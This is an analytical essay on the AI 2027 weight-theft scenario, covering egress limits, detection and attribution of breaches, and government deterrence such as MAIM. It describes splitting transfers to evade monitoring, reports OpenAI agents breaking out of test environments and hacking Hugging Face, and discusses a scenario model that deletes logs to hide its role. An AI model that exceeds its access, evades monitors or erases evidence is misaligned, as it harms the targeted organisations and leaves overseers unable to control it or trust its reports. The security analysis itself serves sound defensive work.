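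## Could terabytes of weights leave a data centre in two hours?

The security levels behind *AI 2027* describe how well a company could protect its weights from theft for two months. In the story, the Chinese attackers need less than two hours to steal them. Based on the figures in *AI 2027*, this is possible only if OpenBrain lets data leave its buildings very fast.

### Twenty-five parts, two minutes each

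Agent-2's weights take up about 3 terabytes, or 3,000 gigabytes (GB). The attackers copy them in about 25 parts of roughly 100 GB, each from a different server. They keep each server's transfer rate below about 1 GB per second to avoid a sudden jump in traffic. The whole site can send around 100 GB per second.

Splitting 3 TB into 25 equal parts would make each part 120 GB, so the original figure is slightly rounded. At 1 GB per second, each part takes two minutes to send. If all 25 left at once, they would use 25 GB per second, a quarter of the site's outgoing capacity. Somebody watching one server at a time would miss the theft because each server's rate is low, but the site's total traffic would jump. If the site normally used a tenth of its capacity, its outgoing traffic would more than triple.

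The attackers don't need to hurry this much. Sending the parts one after another would take 50 minutes and use only 1% of the site's capacity, which leaves over an hour of the two hours for breaking into the servers. The scenario describes a "smash-and-grab" theft, but its figures would allow a quieter one.

### What has to work besides the transfer

To copy the weights, the attackers need an insider's administrator credentials and a flaw in the chips' hardware protection. The credentials get them into OpenBrain's servers, but the servers use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even an administrator can't normally read it. The flaw gives the attackers the encryption keys.

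The theft also succeeds only if OpenBrain doesn't cut the connection. In *AI 2027*, the attackers fool or disable the live monitoring, yet an Agent-1 monitor notices the transfer. Both can be true if the attackers fooled or disabled the systems that could block traffic but missed one that could only raise an alarm. Each part of the weights leaves in two minutes, so an automatic block could act in time, but even a prompt warning may come too late if a person has to read it and decide what to do.

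Splitting the file makes each transfer less conspicuous but creates more chances for the theft to fail. If OpenBrain had a 5% chance of blocking each part, independently of the others, all 25 would get through only 28% of the time. The attackers could fetch a missing part from another server, since many servers run the same model, unless the first blocked transfer made OpenBrain shut everything down.

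These conditions tend to hold or fail together. The same insider might help with both the servers and the monitoring, and a state that has spent years inside a company may know about several flaws. Giving each condition a separate probability and multiplying them all would therefore be a mistake.

### The supplement has a bigger file and a slower theft

Dean's *Security Forecast* supports the story's security levels, but its figures differ from those of the theft.

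| | The theft in the story | The supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | About 3 TB | 8 TB in December 2026, 10 TB in April 2027 |
| Time to copy them | Under two hours | Under two months |
| Speed | Up to 1 GB per second from each of about 25 servers | 2.5 to 5 TB per month, or 1 to 2 megabytes (MB) per second |
| Fast outside connections | About 100 GB per second for the site | Restricting them is the main challenge of level 3 |

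The theft takes place halfway between December and April, so the supplement implies weights of about 9 TB, three times the size in the story. Part of this gap could come from how OpenBrain stores the model. Dean counts one byte per parameter, and at half a byte the weights would take up 4.5 TB. Agent-2 might also be smaller than the largest model of its time. For comparison, Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, which would take up 1 TB at one byte each.

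The difference in size hardly matters at the story's speed, because transferring 9 TB at 25 GB per second would take six minutes. A two-hour theft is also consistent with Dean's test, in which two months is the attacker's deadline.

The deadline implies a minimum speed, which Dean also lists. Stealing 10 TB in two months requires copying 5 TB a month, the rate he gives for April 2027. That is about 2 MB per second, slower than many home internet connections. If all 25 servers in the story sent data at once, the transfer would be about 13,000 times faster. Dean's figures for December 2026 don't fit the deadline, since copying 8 TB at 2.5 TB a month would take more than three months.

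The two documents are harder to reconcile on outside connections. In both, OpenBrain has reached level 3 before the theft, which for Dean means that it has restricted those connections. But in February 2027 an attacker can still send out several terabytes within minutes. The limits that OpenBrain imposes after the theft are much the same as those already in place in the supplement's forecast.

The two accounts could agree if OpenBrain restricted the connections for ordinary staff but let administrators lift the limits, because the insider's credentials would then open the network as well as the servers. OpenBrain may also have protected some data centres before others. Dean's unrounded score for December 2026 is 3.3, so OpenBrain has only recently reached level 3. However, neither document gives such an explanation. More probably, the theft scene was written with ordinary data centre connections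 in mind, and nobody checked it against the supplement.

### How an egress limit slows a theft

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. It relies on weights being far larger than most of what a company needs to send out. The table shows how long a thief would need to take the weights if the whole allowance went to stolen data.

| Limit for the site | 1 TB | 3 TB | 10 TB |
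|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GB per second | 40 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 3.5 days | 12 days |
| 2 MB per second | 6 days | 17 days | 58 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 116 days | 347 days | 3.2 years |

A limit of 400 MB per second would stop anyone from taking 3 TB in two hours. That is only 1/250 of the capacity of the site in *AI 2027*. Delaying the theft by two months would require a limit of about 0.6 MB per second.

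A limit on outgoing data works even if the defender never finds the intruder. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which uses such limits. The argument holds for a network as long as the attackers can't change the limit. It doesn't cover a disk somebody carries out of the building, unless guards check for disks too.

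A strict limit can also cut off paying customers. Suppose a data centre sends ten million people ten pages of text a day each, about 30 kilobytes per person. That comes to 300 GB a day, or 3.5 MB per second, so the limit can't be lower. A thief who used a tenth of that traffic unnoticed would need 100 days to take 3 TB. If the company also sent images or video, the limit would have to be much higher, and the theft could be faster.

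Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size by compressing them with a language model adjusted to the subject. Sending the same answers would then take less data, so the limit in the example above could be roughly ten times lower. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps the defender more than the thief.

They also tested a much stricter arrangement. A weaker model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits per problem have to leave the protected site. They used problems that the weaker model, Claude Haiku, had failed and the stronger one, Claude Opus, had solved. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

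However, Haiku did almost as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 11% alone and 7% with Opus's help. Opus helped most in geometry, raising the share solved from 28% to 37%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving Haiku another chance to think. The experiment doesn't yet show that a company could keep its best model behind such a narrow connection and still sell what the model can do. Ordinary compression is a more realistic way to tighten limits.

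OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so it would have less trouble with customers, but the traffic between its own sites would be a problem. In March 2027 it runs copies of Agent-2 in three data centres and updates the weights every day in two more. Sending each day's 3 TB version to another site takes at least 35 MB per second. OpenBrain leaves these links fast even after the theft, so a thief could copy the model to the least protected site and try to get it out from there.

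### Anthropic's limits since 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security measures, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These controls slow outgoing traffic, and other systems can block traffic if an unusually high volume suggests a theft. The measures also require two people to approve access to the weights and allow only approved software on certain machines. According to Anthropic, setting up the bandwidth controls required it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders.

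Anthropic did not say how low the limits were, so an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies. It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who controlled much of its network. This implies that they weren't that low in 2025. In a longer report on the new protections, the company admitted that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

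Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 security measures for an attack like the one in *AI 2027*. Under its May 2025 safety policy, it judges ASL-3 security by how well it protects against non-state attackers, and the standard does not cover insiders working for a foreign government.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, lists projects the company was considering in February 2026. They included keeping models inside confidential computing throughout their development, and making researchers use every model through a controlled interface so that they never touched the raw weights. In April Anthropic chose two other projects, a small trial of research on isolated networks and a way to verify that a reply came from a particular set of weights. Verification is mainly a defence against tampering, but it could also make it harder to hide stolen data in a model's replies.

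According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company postponed the first phase of its isolation project in May 2026 to concentrate on ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolation "in the near future". It had mostly been testing how much isolation would slow its work, and had paid less attention to the physical security that isolation would also require.

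In the same update, Anthropic aimed to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap also describes it as plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, about when China steals Agent-2 in the story. If both dates hold, the company would have a model well worth stealing several months before it expected to finish these improvements. Anthropic has removed some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may have a strict limit that it hasn't published.

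### Smaller files and better hackers

A limit that works today may not work for long, because the file could shrink. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, though they tested this mainly on small open models. At the lower figure, 3 TB would become less than 190 GB, and the company would have to lower its limit 16-fold to get the same delay. Leading models may themselves get smaller too. In Dean's scenario, they peak at 10 TB in April 2027 and fall to 5 TB by December, as automated research makes them more efficient.

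AI could also help the attackers get in. Dean measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a team of five top professionals would need. He forecasts that in December 2026 OpenBrain's best model will manage five-hour tasks and DeepCent's will manage two-hour tasks. OpenBrain would therefore have the better AI for finding and fixing its own weaknesses. But the attackers need only one flaw that OpenBrain has missed, and they can combine a weaker model with human experts and an insider. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests that AI can already help attackers gain the kind of access the theft requires.

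Dean tentatively expects defence to have the advantage by 2028, as AI systems keep finding and repairing weaknesses. That would be too late to protect Agent-2. In the meantime, a company can require two people to approve access to the weights, so that a spy would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. This would help less if attackers could use a hardware flaw to bypass the approval system.

Hardware protection gives the defender another barrier, but it often relies on the same type of chip in thousands of servers, so a flaw in one may affect them all. Replacing chips also takes much longer than changing a password. Dean placed leading American companies only at level 2 in December 2024, even though he guessed that they were already relying on Nvidia's confidential computing.

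### Speed, access or stealth

Speed is the least well-supported part of the theft in *AI 2027*. Modern connections are easily fast enough, but OpenBrain controls how much of that capacity an attacker can use, and in the supplement it restricts its fastest connections before the theft. A company that took level 3 seriously could rule out a two-hour theft even with a fairly generous limit on outgoing data.

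Access is harder to rule out. The attackers need both an insider and a flaw in the hardware, which is difficult for a criminal gang but much less so for a state that has spent years preparing. An egress limit doesn't keep them out of the servers, but it forces them to stay there longer, which makes stealth much more important.

In the story, the attackers have to avoid a response for less than two hours. At 2 MB per second, they would have to stay hidden for 17 days to take 3 TB, or 52 days to take the 9 TB in the supplement. If OpenBrain had a 2% chance of catching them each day, they would succeed about 71% of the time with the smaller file and 35% with the larger one. China might still accept those odds, but the stolen model would be less valuable by the time it arrived. If China started copying 9 TB at the beginning of February 2027, it would finish in late March, the month in which OpenBrain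 develops Agent-3.

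## Would anyone notice, and could they say who did it?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-2 on the morning it happens, and the President soon retaliates against China. Before a president can retaliate, someone at the company has to notice the intrusion, work out that the attackers took the weights, identify the thief and tell the government. Voters and most of Congress can react only after a fifth step, when someone tells the public. Each step can fail or take months, and the scenarios differ in how many steps they include.

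### Which steps the scenarios include

In *AI 2027*, the first four steps take very little time. The weak step is identifying the thief. There are unmistakable signs of a "nation-state-level operation", but they don't show which state did it, and Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time. The attackers also send the weights to China through several channels that hide where the data is going. The story never explains how American officials rule out Russia before they attack DeepCent. They may have a source in Beijing, or see DeepCent's models improve, but learning who did it either way would probably take longer than a morning.

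Catching the insider might not reveal which government was behind the theft. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in the scenario's *Footnotes* that the last spy at OpenBrain may believe the secrets are going to a different country or organisation, so even a full confession could name the wrong government.

OpenBrain's decision to tell the government is easier to believe. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which is almost the only body that could stop it, and expects officials to be displeased if they find out for themselves. But it cites its models' dangerous abilities as a reason to keep the public uninformed, and nobody announces the theft before the story splits into its two endings. The public first hears about Agent-4 in October, through a leaked memo about misalignment. So even *AI 2027* doesn't describe a theft that America openly blames on China.

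In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the first theft is "not subtle" and the US government responds, but the second gets through none of the five steps. Nobody in Clymer's story seems to notice either theft.

### A poll and an invented example

Dean's supplement estimates that the US government would find out within a month, which is longer than it takes in the story. The estimate is based on the small Zoom poll of January 2025. Participants gave a slightly less than even chance (46.9%) that, if a state stole frontier weights from the US in 2027, the government would learn of it in under a month. Dean raised this slightly because officials in the story watch AI companies more closely.

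The question didn't cover whether the government would know which state was responsible, or whether it would tell anyone. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much those extra steps matter. Each is the chance that a step happens within a month of a theft, if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices an intrusion | 70% | 70% |
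| It works out that the thief has the weights | 80% | 56% |
| Investigators correctly identify the thief | 60% | 34% |
| The company tells the government | 90% | 30% |
| Somebody tells the public | 30% | 9% |

The first, second and fourth steps give a 50% chance that officials learn of the theft, close to the poll's figure, if the company would be just as likely to tell the government without knowing the culprit. But only 9% of thefts would become public with the right culprit named. If the chance of a theft in some period were 50%, the chance of a theft that was publicly attributed to the right culprit would be under 5%. Even with an 80% chance at every step, two in three thefts would not be publicly attributed to the right culprit.

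Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, and this list leaves out the possibility that the government learns of a theft from its own spies before the company notices. If American intelligence had an independent 25% chance of learning who had the weights this way, the chance that the government knows both that a theft happened and who did it would rise from 30% to 48%.

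The plot of *AI 2027* also doesn't need every step. OpenBrain would tighten its security once it knew the weights had been stolen, whoever took them. Retaliation requires knowing who did it, but not announcing it publicly. Only public anger at China requires all five steps, and in the story the theft doesn't cause any.

By the same numbers, silence is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a state stole a leading model last month. If 91% of thefts would not yet be public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 18.5%.

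### How long earlier intrusions took to come out

A company's belief about who broke in can keep it from reporting a breach to the authorities, as happened at OpenAI. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, and took details from their conversations. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024.

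The executives may have been right about the hacker, but an AI company knows much less about foreign spies than the FBI does. By keeping the breach to itself, OpenAI gave up its best chance of finding out if they were wrong. A company that mistakes a state's operation for a lone hacker's could stop the chain at the third step without meaning to hide anything. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

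State hackers can stay hidden for much longer than the two months in Dean's test. Russian intelligence got into the software company SolarWinds in September 2019 and later hid malicious code in an update that about 18,000 customers received. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, uncovered the operation in December 2020, some 15 months after it began, and the public heard within days. The US government called the operation likely Russian in January 2021 and formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, that April.

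Attribution was faster in 2023, when a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. The intrusion began in mid-May. The State Department noticed it in mid-June and told Microsoft, which publicly blamed a China-based group on 11 July. A government review published in April 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. Investigators can therefore identify intruders long before they learn how the break-in happened or what else the intruders may have.

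In both cases, the attackers had many victims, and the victim that raised the alarm was not the company whose software or key they had used to get in. A thief who copies one model from one company gives outsiders fewer chances to notice.

Typical intrusions are discovered sooner. In the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 when an outside party, such as the police, told the victim. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found and include ransomware attacks, in which the intruders reveal themselves to demand payment, so a careful state thief would probably go unnoticed for longer.

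A company that takes eleven days to notice a theft cannot stop one that takes two hours. With an egress limit of 2 MB per second, a thief who started copying on the first day would have about 1.9 TB of a 3 TB file by the time the company noticed. The company could still save the rest, though it might struggle to establish how much had already been copied.

### Hugging Face names an attacker it can't identify

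The dates of most of the steps in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models are public, although the attack was not a theft of frontier weights. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face's co-founder, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In under a week, Hugging Face had noticed the attack, made a first estimate of what the attacker had accessed, and told both law enforcement and the public.

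Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in much the way OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, which supports this part of the scenario. An AI system that sorts security alerts connected several weak signals and flagged the attack. Such detection is of little use, however, unless staff act on it quickly. The attack had spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend, and afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

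AI also helped Hugging Face work out what had happened. The company's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers. OpenBrain would have its own unrestricted models for such work, so it could expect to be at least as quick.

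Hugging Face couldn't say who was responsible. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and suggested that the model behind them was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted one with open weights. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework was behind the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later explained that the main model responsible was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, a possibility Hugging Face hadn't suggested.

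OpenAI found out that day, almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, the company was investigating its own systems and asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

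Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. If Willison is right, OpenAI made contact four days before it learned that it was the source of the attack.

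Identifying the culprit took a week from the end of the attack, but that is a poor guide to how quickly anyone would identify a foreign thief. The attacker's owner called Hugging Face and then admitted responsibility, which Chinese intelligence wouldn't do. But Hugging Face had only its own evidence and outside specialists to go on, while American agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources abroad. They could plausibly identify a state faster than a private company could, although in the SolarWinds case they took weeks to say even that Russia was the likely culprit.

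OpenAI's own monitoring also did worse than OpenBrain's does in the story. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. One source in the Straits Times report described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, though Reuters couldn't establish whether those incidents involved the same agent. The models that watch the network in *AI 2027* have an easier task, because a transfer of several terabytes is more conspicuous than an agent probing software it is allowed to use.

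The known extent of the agents' activity kept growing. In late July, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the agents also got into four accounts on other services, using one to relay their traffic and another to store data. In September, an independent researcher found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to its servers from 13 May. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) says that OpenAI had disclosed only part of this activity and that there was no evidence of a breach in May. OpenAI employees reportedly recognised their AI's role in the case of RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside group had investigated.

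These discoveries suggest that 80% may be too high for the second step, at least within a month. OpenAI owned the attacker, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its account of events, yet an outsider was still adding to the record two months later. It should be easier to tell whether someone copied one large file, unless the thief could delete the logs.

| Intrusion | Began | Noticed | Culprit identified | Authorities informed | Public informed |
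|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Executives suspected a private individual | Not by OpenAI at the time | July 2024, by the press |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | January to April 2021 | December 2020 | December 2020 |
| Storm-0558 | May 2023 | June 2023 | July 2023 | June 2023, when the State Department noticed | July 2023 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 16 July; culprit on 21 July |

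### When the government hears late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Attribution was not an obstacle once OpenAI had traced the activity to its own agent, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, about three months after the files were opened. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has already developed Agent-3 three months after Agent-2 is stolen.

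American politicians have had trouble getting a full picture of security lapses at AI companies. In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent lapses, including how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. On 2 September, Representative Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic had not addressed this question. Casar is a critic of both companies, and Anthropic may have told officials privately what it didn't tell Congress. But a 90% chance that a company tells the government within a month looks high for incidents in general, though it is more reasonable for a theft by a foreign state, because the company would want the government's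 help.

### If nobody notices

A thief gains most when the victim doesn't notice the theft. *AI 2027* includes a single theft, but if OpenBrain didn't notice it, the company would have no reason to restrict its connections or search for the insider. China could then keep stealing models by the same route, starting with Agent-3.

China would have to hide its progress as well as the intrusion. The sudden jump in DeepCent's abilities in the 2026 scenario could reasonably make American officials suspect theft, but distillation or a real Chinese discovery might also explain some of it. If the United States assumed that every Chinese advance was stolen, it would sometimes retaliate for a theft that never happened.

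The secrecy also misleads American officials in that scenario who are deciding whether to shut down Agent-4. They worry that a shutdown would risk losing the race to China, but they don't know that their lead is already disappearing. If they had known, they might have kept Agent-4 running out of fear, or pushed harder for a joint pause because both countries now had the same dangerous model. The scenario doesn't explore either possibility.

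Investigators are unlikely to correct the mistake, because Agent-4 clears its own logs of evidence about its part in the theft before the government tests it. A company that lets a model guard its network may also depend on that model to find out what went wrong. Keeping copies of the logs that the model can't alter would solve this problem, provided somebody other than the model reads them.

### If America blames the wrong party

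If Russia had stolen Agent-2 and American officials had blamed China, the President would have attacked DeepCent for something it hadn't done, and Russia would have kept the model unpunished. Officials would also have thought China was closer to catching up than it was. In October, the committee deciding whether to slow down would have underestimated the American lead and might have kept using Agent-4 to protect it.

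Officials could also make the opposite mistake and take a Chinese theft for an employee trying to sell the model. They might then treat it as a police matter while DeepCent got the model running. A misaligned model with access to the logs could encourage either mistake. If it could delete the evidence pointing to the real thief, it wouldn't need to invent much.

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside. The SVR was formally named four months after the SolarWinds operation was discovered. In *AI 2027*, a delay that long after the theft of Agent-2 would last until June, when OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Officials would probably have to choose a response based on evidence they would ordinarily consider too thin.

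### If only the intelligence services know

Agencies that learn of a theft from a source in Beijing may not be able to use what they know. Warning OpenBrain could expose the source, especially if the company still has Chinese spies on its staff. The agencies could ask for better security without giving the reason, but a company that doesn't know it has lost a model may resist measures that slow its research. OpenBrain's American rivals would have even less reason to accept such measures.

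*AI 2027* comes close to this situation, except that OpenBrain knows too. In October, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies tell Congress that an arms race is under way, and Congress doesn't believe them. The theft would be their best evidence, but they never use it in the story. Disclosing the theft might persuade some legislators, though others could ask why a company that had already lost one model to China should be trusted with a more dangerous one.

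## What would governments do after a theft?

A government that learns of a theft can't get the weights back, because the thief can make unlimited copies of the file. The government can still protect the next model, retaliate or negotiate. In *AI 2027*, the White House puts military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team, orders cyberattacks on DeepCent and moves forces near Taiwan. When China later tries to negotiate, American diplomats aren't interested.

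### Sabotage that takes months to matter

The cyberattacks achieve little at first, partly because DeepCent's largest site has no outside connections. Dean's security supplement suggests that America's advantage in AI hacking is also too small. Participants in his January 2025 Zoom poll estimated that America's AI would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI could before sabotage could add a month to America's lead within three months. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's best model handles tasks only 2.5 times as long as DeepCent's in December 2026, and 2.4 times as long the following April. DeepCent can also use the stolen Agent-2 to look for weaknesses in its own network.

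By December 2027, America's advantage reaches fiftyfold and its sabotage slows DeepCent by 40%, up from 3% in April. Dean expects both sides to keep their attacks secret at first, because a hidden bug can delay a rival's work for weeks or months. Secrecy makes the sabotage more effective but weakens it as punishment, since China can't learn from an attack it doesn't know about.

In August 2027, American officials prepare for the situation to get worse. The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and diplomats consider what an AI treaty might look like. The diplomats note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties could be a starting point, but the government would rather increase its lead.

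### Securing the next model

Dean allows OpenBrain about twelve months to get from SL3 to SL5. He asked participants at his two security workshops how quickly a government could do this, and whether a company could do it alone.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If Washington learns that China has stolen a model that can solve every problem on a standard hacking test, will it urgently step in and reach SL5 within six months? | The small Zoom group | 33% chance |
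| Would a top-priority government programme with over $100 billion reach SL5 in under six months? | 27 people in Berkeley | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| Is it true that no company will reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help? | The same 27 people | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |

Dean cites the 33% as a reason for choosing twelve months. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since a 33% chance of success in every six-month period would give a 55% chance over a year. But the Zoom question combined two uncertainties, whether the US government would try and whether it would succeed in time. Someone who was sure that a determined government could succeed in six months would still answer 33% if they thought there was only a one-in-three chance that the US government would try. Allowing another six months might not raise that person's estimate at all.

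The same group gave a 47% chance that the government would learn of a theft within a month. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 15% chance that the government would both learn of the theft that quickly and reach SL5 within the following six months. The exact number means little because the participants were few and the events hypothetical, but the polls don't support the idea that a theft would lead to strong security almost immediately.

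In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 before it reaches security level 5 (SL5) in December 2027. A government that wanted to protect Agent-3 fully would have had to start working toward SL5 well before China stole Agent-2.

### Deterring the leader instead of the thief

Governments might also act before anyone steals a model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country close to building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

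Suppose America is about to hand its AI research over entirely to AI systems. China can't be sure that America would use the resulting superintelligence peacefully, and new weapons developed by the superintelligence might make China's nuclear deterrent useless. A promise of restraint wouldn't help if America lost control of the system. China has a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, and if America expects this, it has less reason to attempt the project. The same argument applies to a Chinese project that threatens America.

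Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such sabotage is feasible because leading AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, they depend on fragile chip supply chains, and most of the companies have lax security. The proposed escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and missile strikes, to wider hostilities. A state would start near the bottom to give its rival a chance to back down.

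Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on espionage, because each side has to know how close the other is to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights on the escalation ladder as a form of covert sabotage, more serious than ordinary spying. Theft leaves the victim's project undamaged, but a commenter defending MAIM online called it "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This makes sense if the danger is that one country will dominate the other, but theft increases the danger that somebody will lose control of an AI system, since two countries then have it.

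Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could protect their weights from a superpower, and would focus on keeping weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage is unlikely to deter. That goal is closer to SL3 than to SL5 on RAND's scale, because the attackers SL3 is meant to stop include terrorist groups. But if several governments steal a model, keeping it from terrorists depends on whichever government guards its copy least well.

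Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer to start a war if it lost hope of both sabotaging its rivals' projects and stealing their best models. By this reasoning, the response in *AI 2027* could be dangerous, because a government that rushed OpenBrain to SL5 after a theft would take away both hopes. Governments therefore have reason to talk to rivals while improving security, but the risk of war is a weak reason to leave the weights exposed, since Russia could also use a stolen model to prepare for war.

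### Would the threat work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that AI sabotage can work like nuclear deterrence. They point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. A threat of sabotage may also not be credible, because America could threaten to retaliate. In 2018 it announced that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

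They also argue that theft weakens the case for sabotage. If China can steal the best American model, it can stay close behind, and America may never get the overwhelming lead that would justify an attack. The commenter who defended MAIM replied that a short gap in time can be a large gap in ability once AI speeds up research. In *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027 equals years of ordinary research. One theft therefore might not remove the motive for sabotage, especially if the victim could stop the thief from taking the next model.

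Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a recognisable line, and that most projections put it months or years before superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. Nobody has shut down America's power grid with a cyberattack, although America has never said exactly which attacks it would answer with force. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had no reason to attack the grid outside a war, but they would have a strong reason to build superintelligence.

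In their view, sabotage can also deter a project even if no one knows who carried it out, since the developer loses its progress either way. That argument works for preventive sabotage, but it doesn't help a president responding to a theft, who has to know whom to punish.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only its writer's own views, warns that sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises the writer had seen, including the one behind *AI 2027*, America and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither halted the other's. The writer acknowledges that the sample is limited, and facilitators decided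 how well the attacks worked.

The essay also argues that the original proposal's reasoning is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten other targets, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be much more likely to start a war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that even a credible threat might not deter a country, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Neither point implies that states would abandon the race, but Hendrycks and Khoja believe that, in practice, a state expecting sabotage wouldn't race regardless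 of the consequences.

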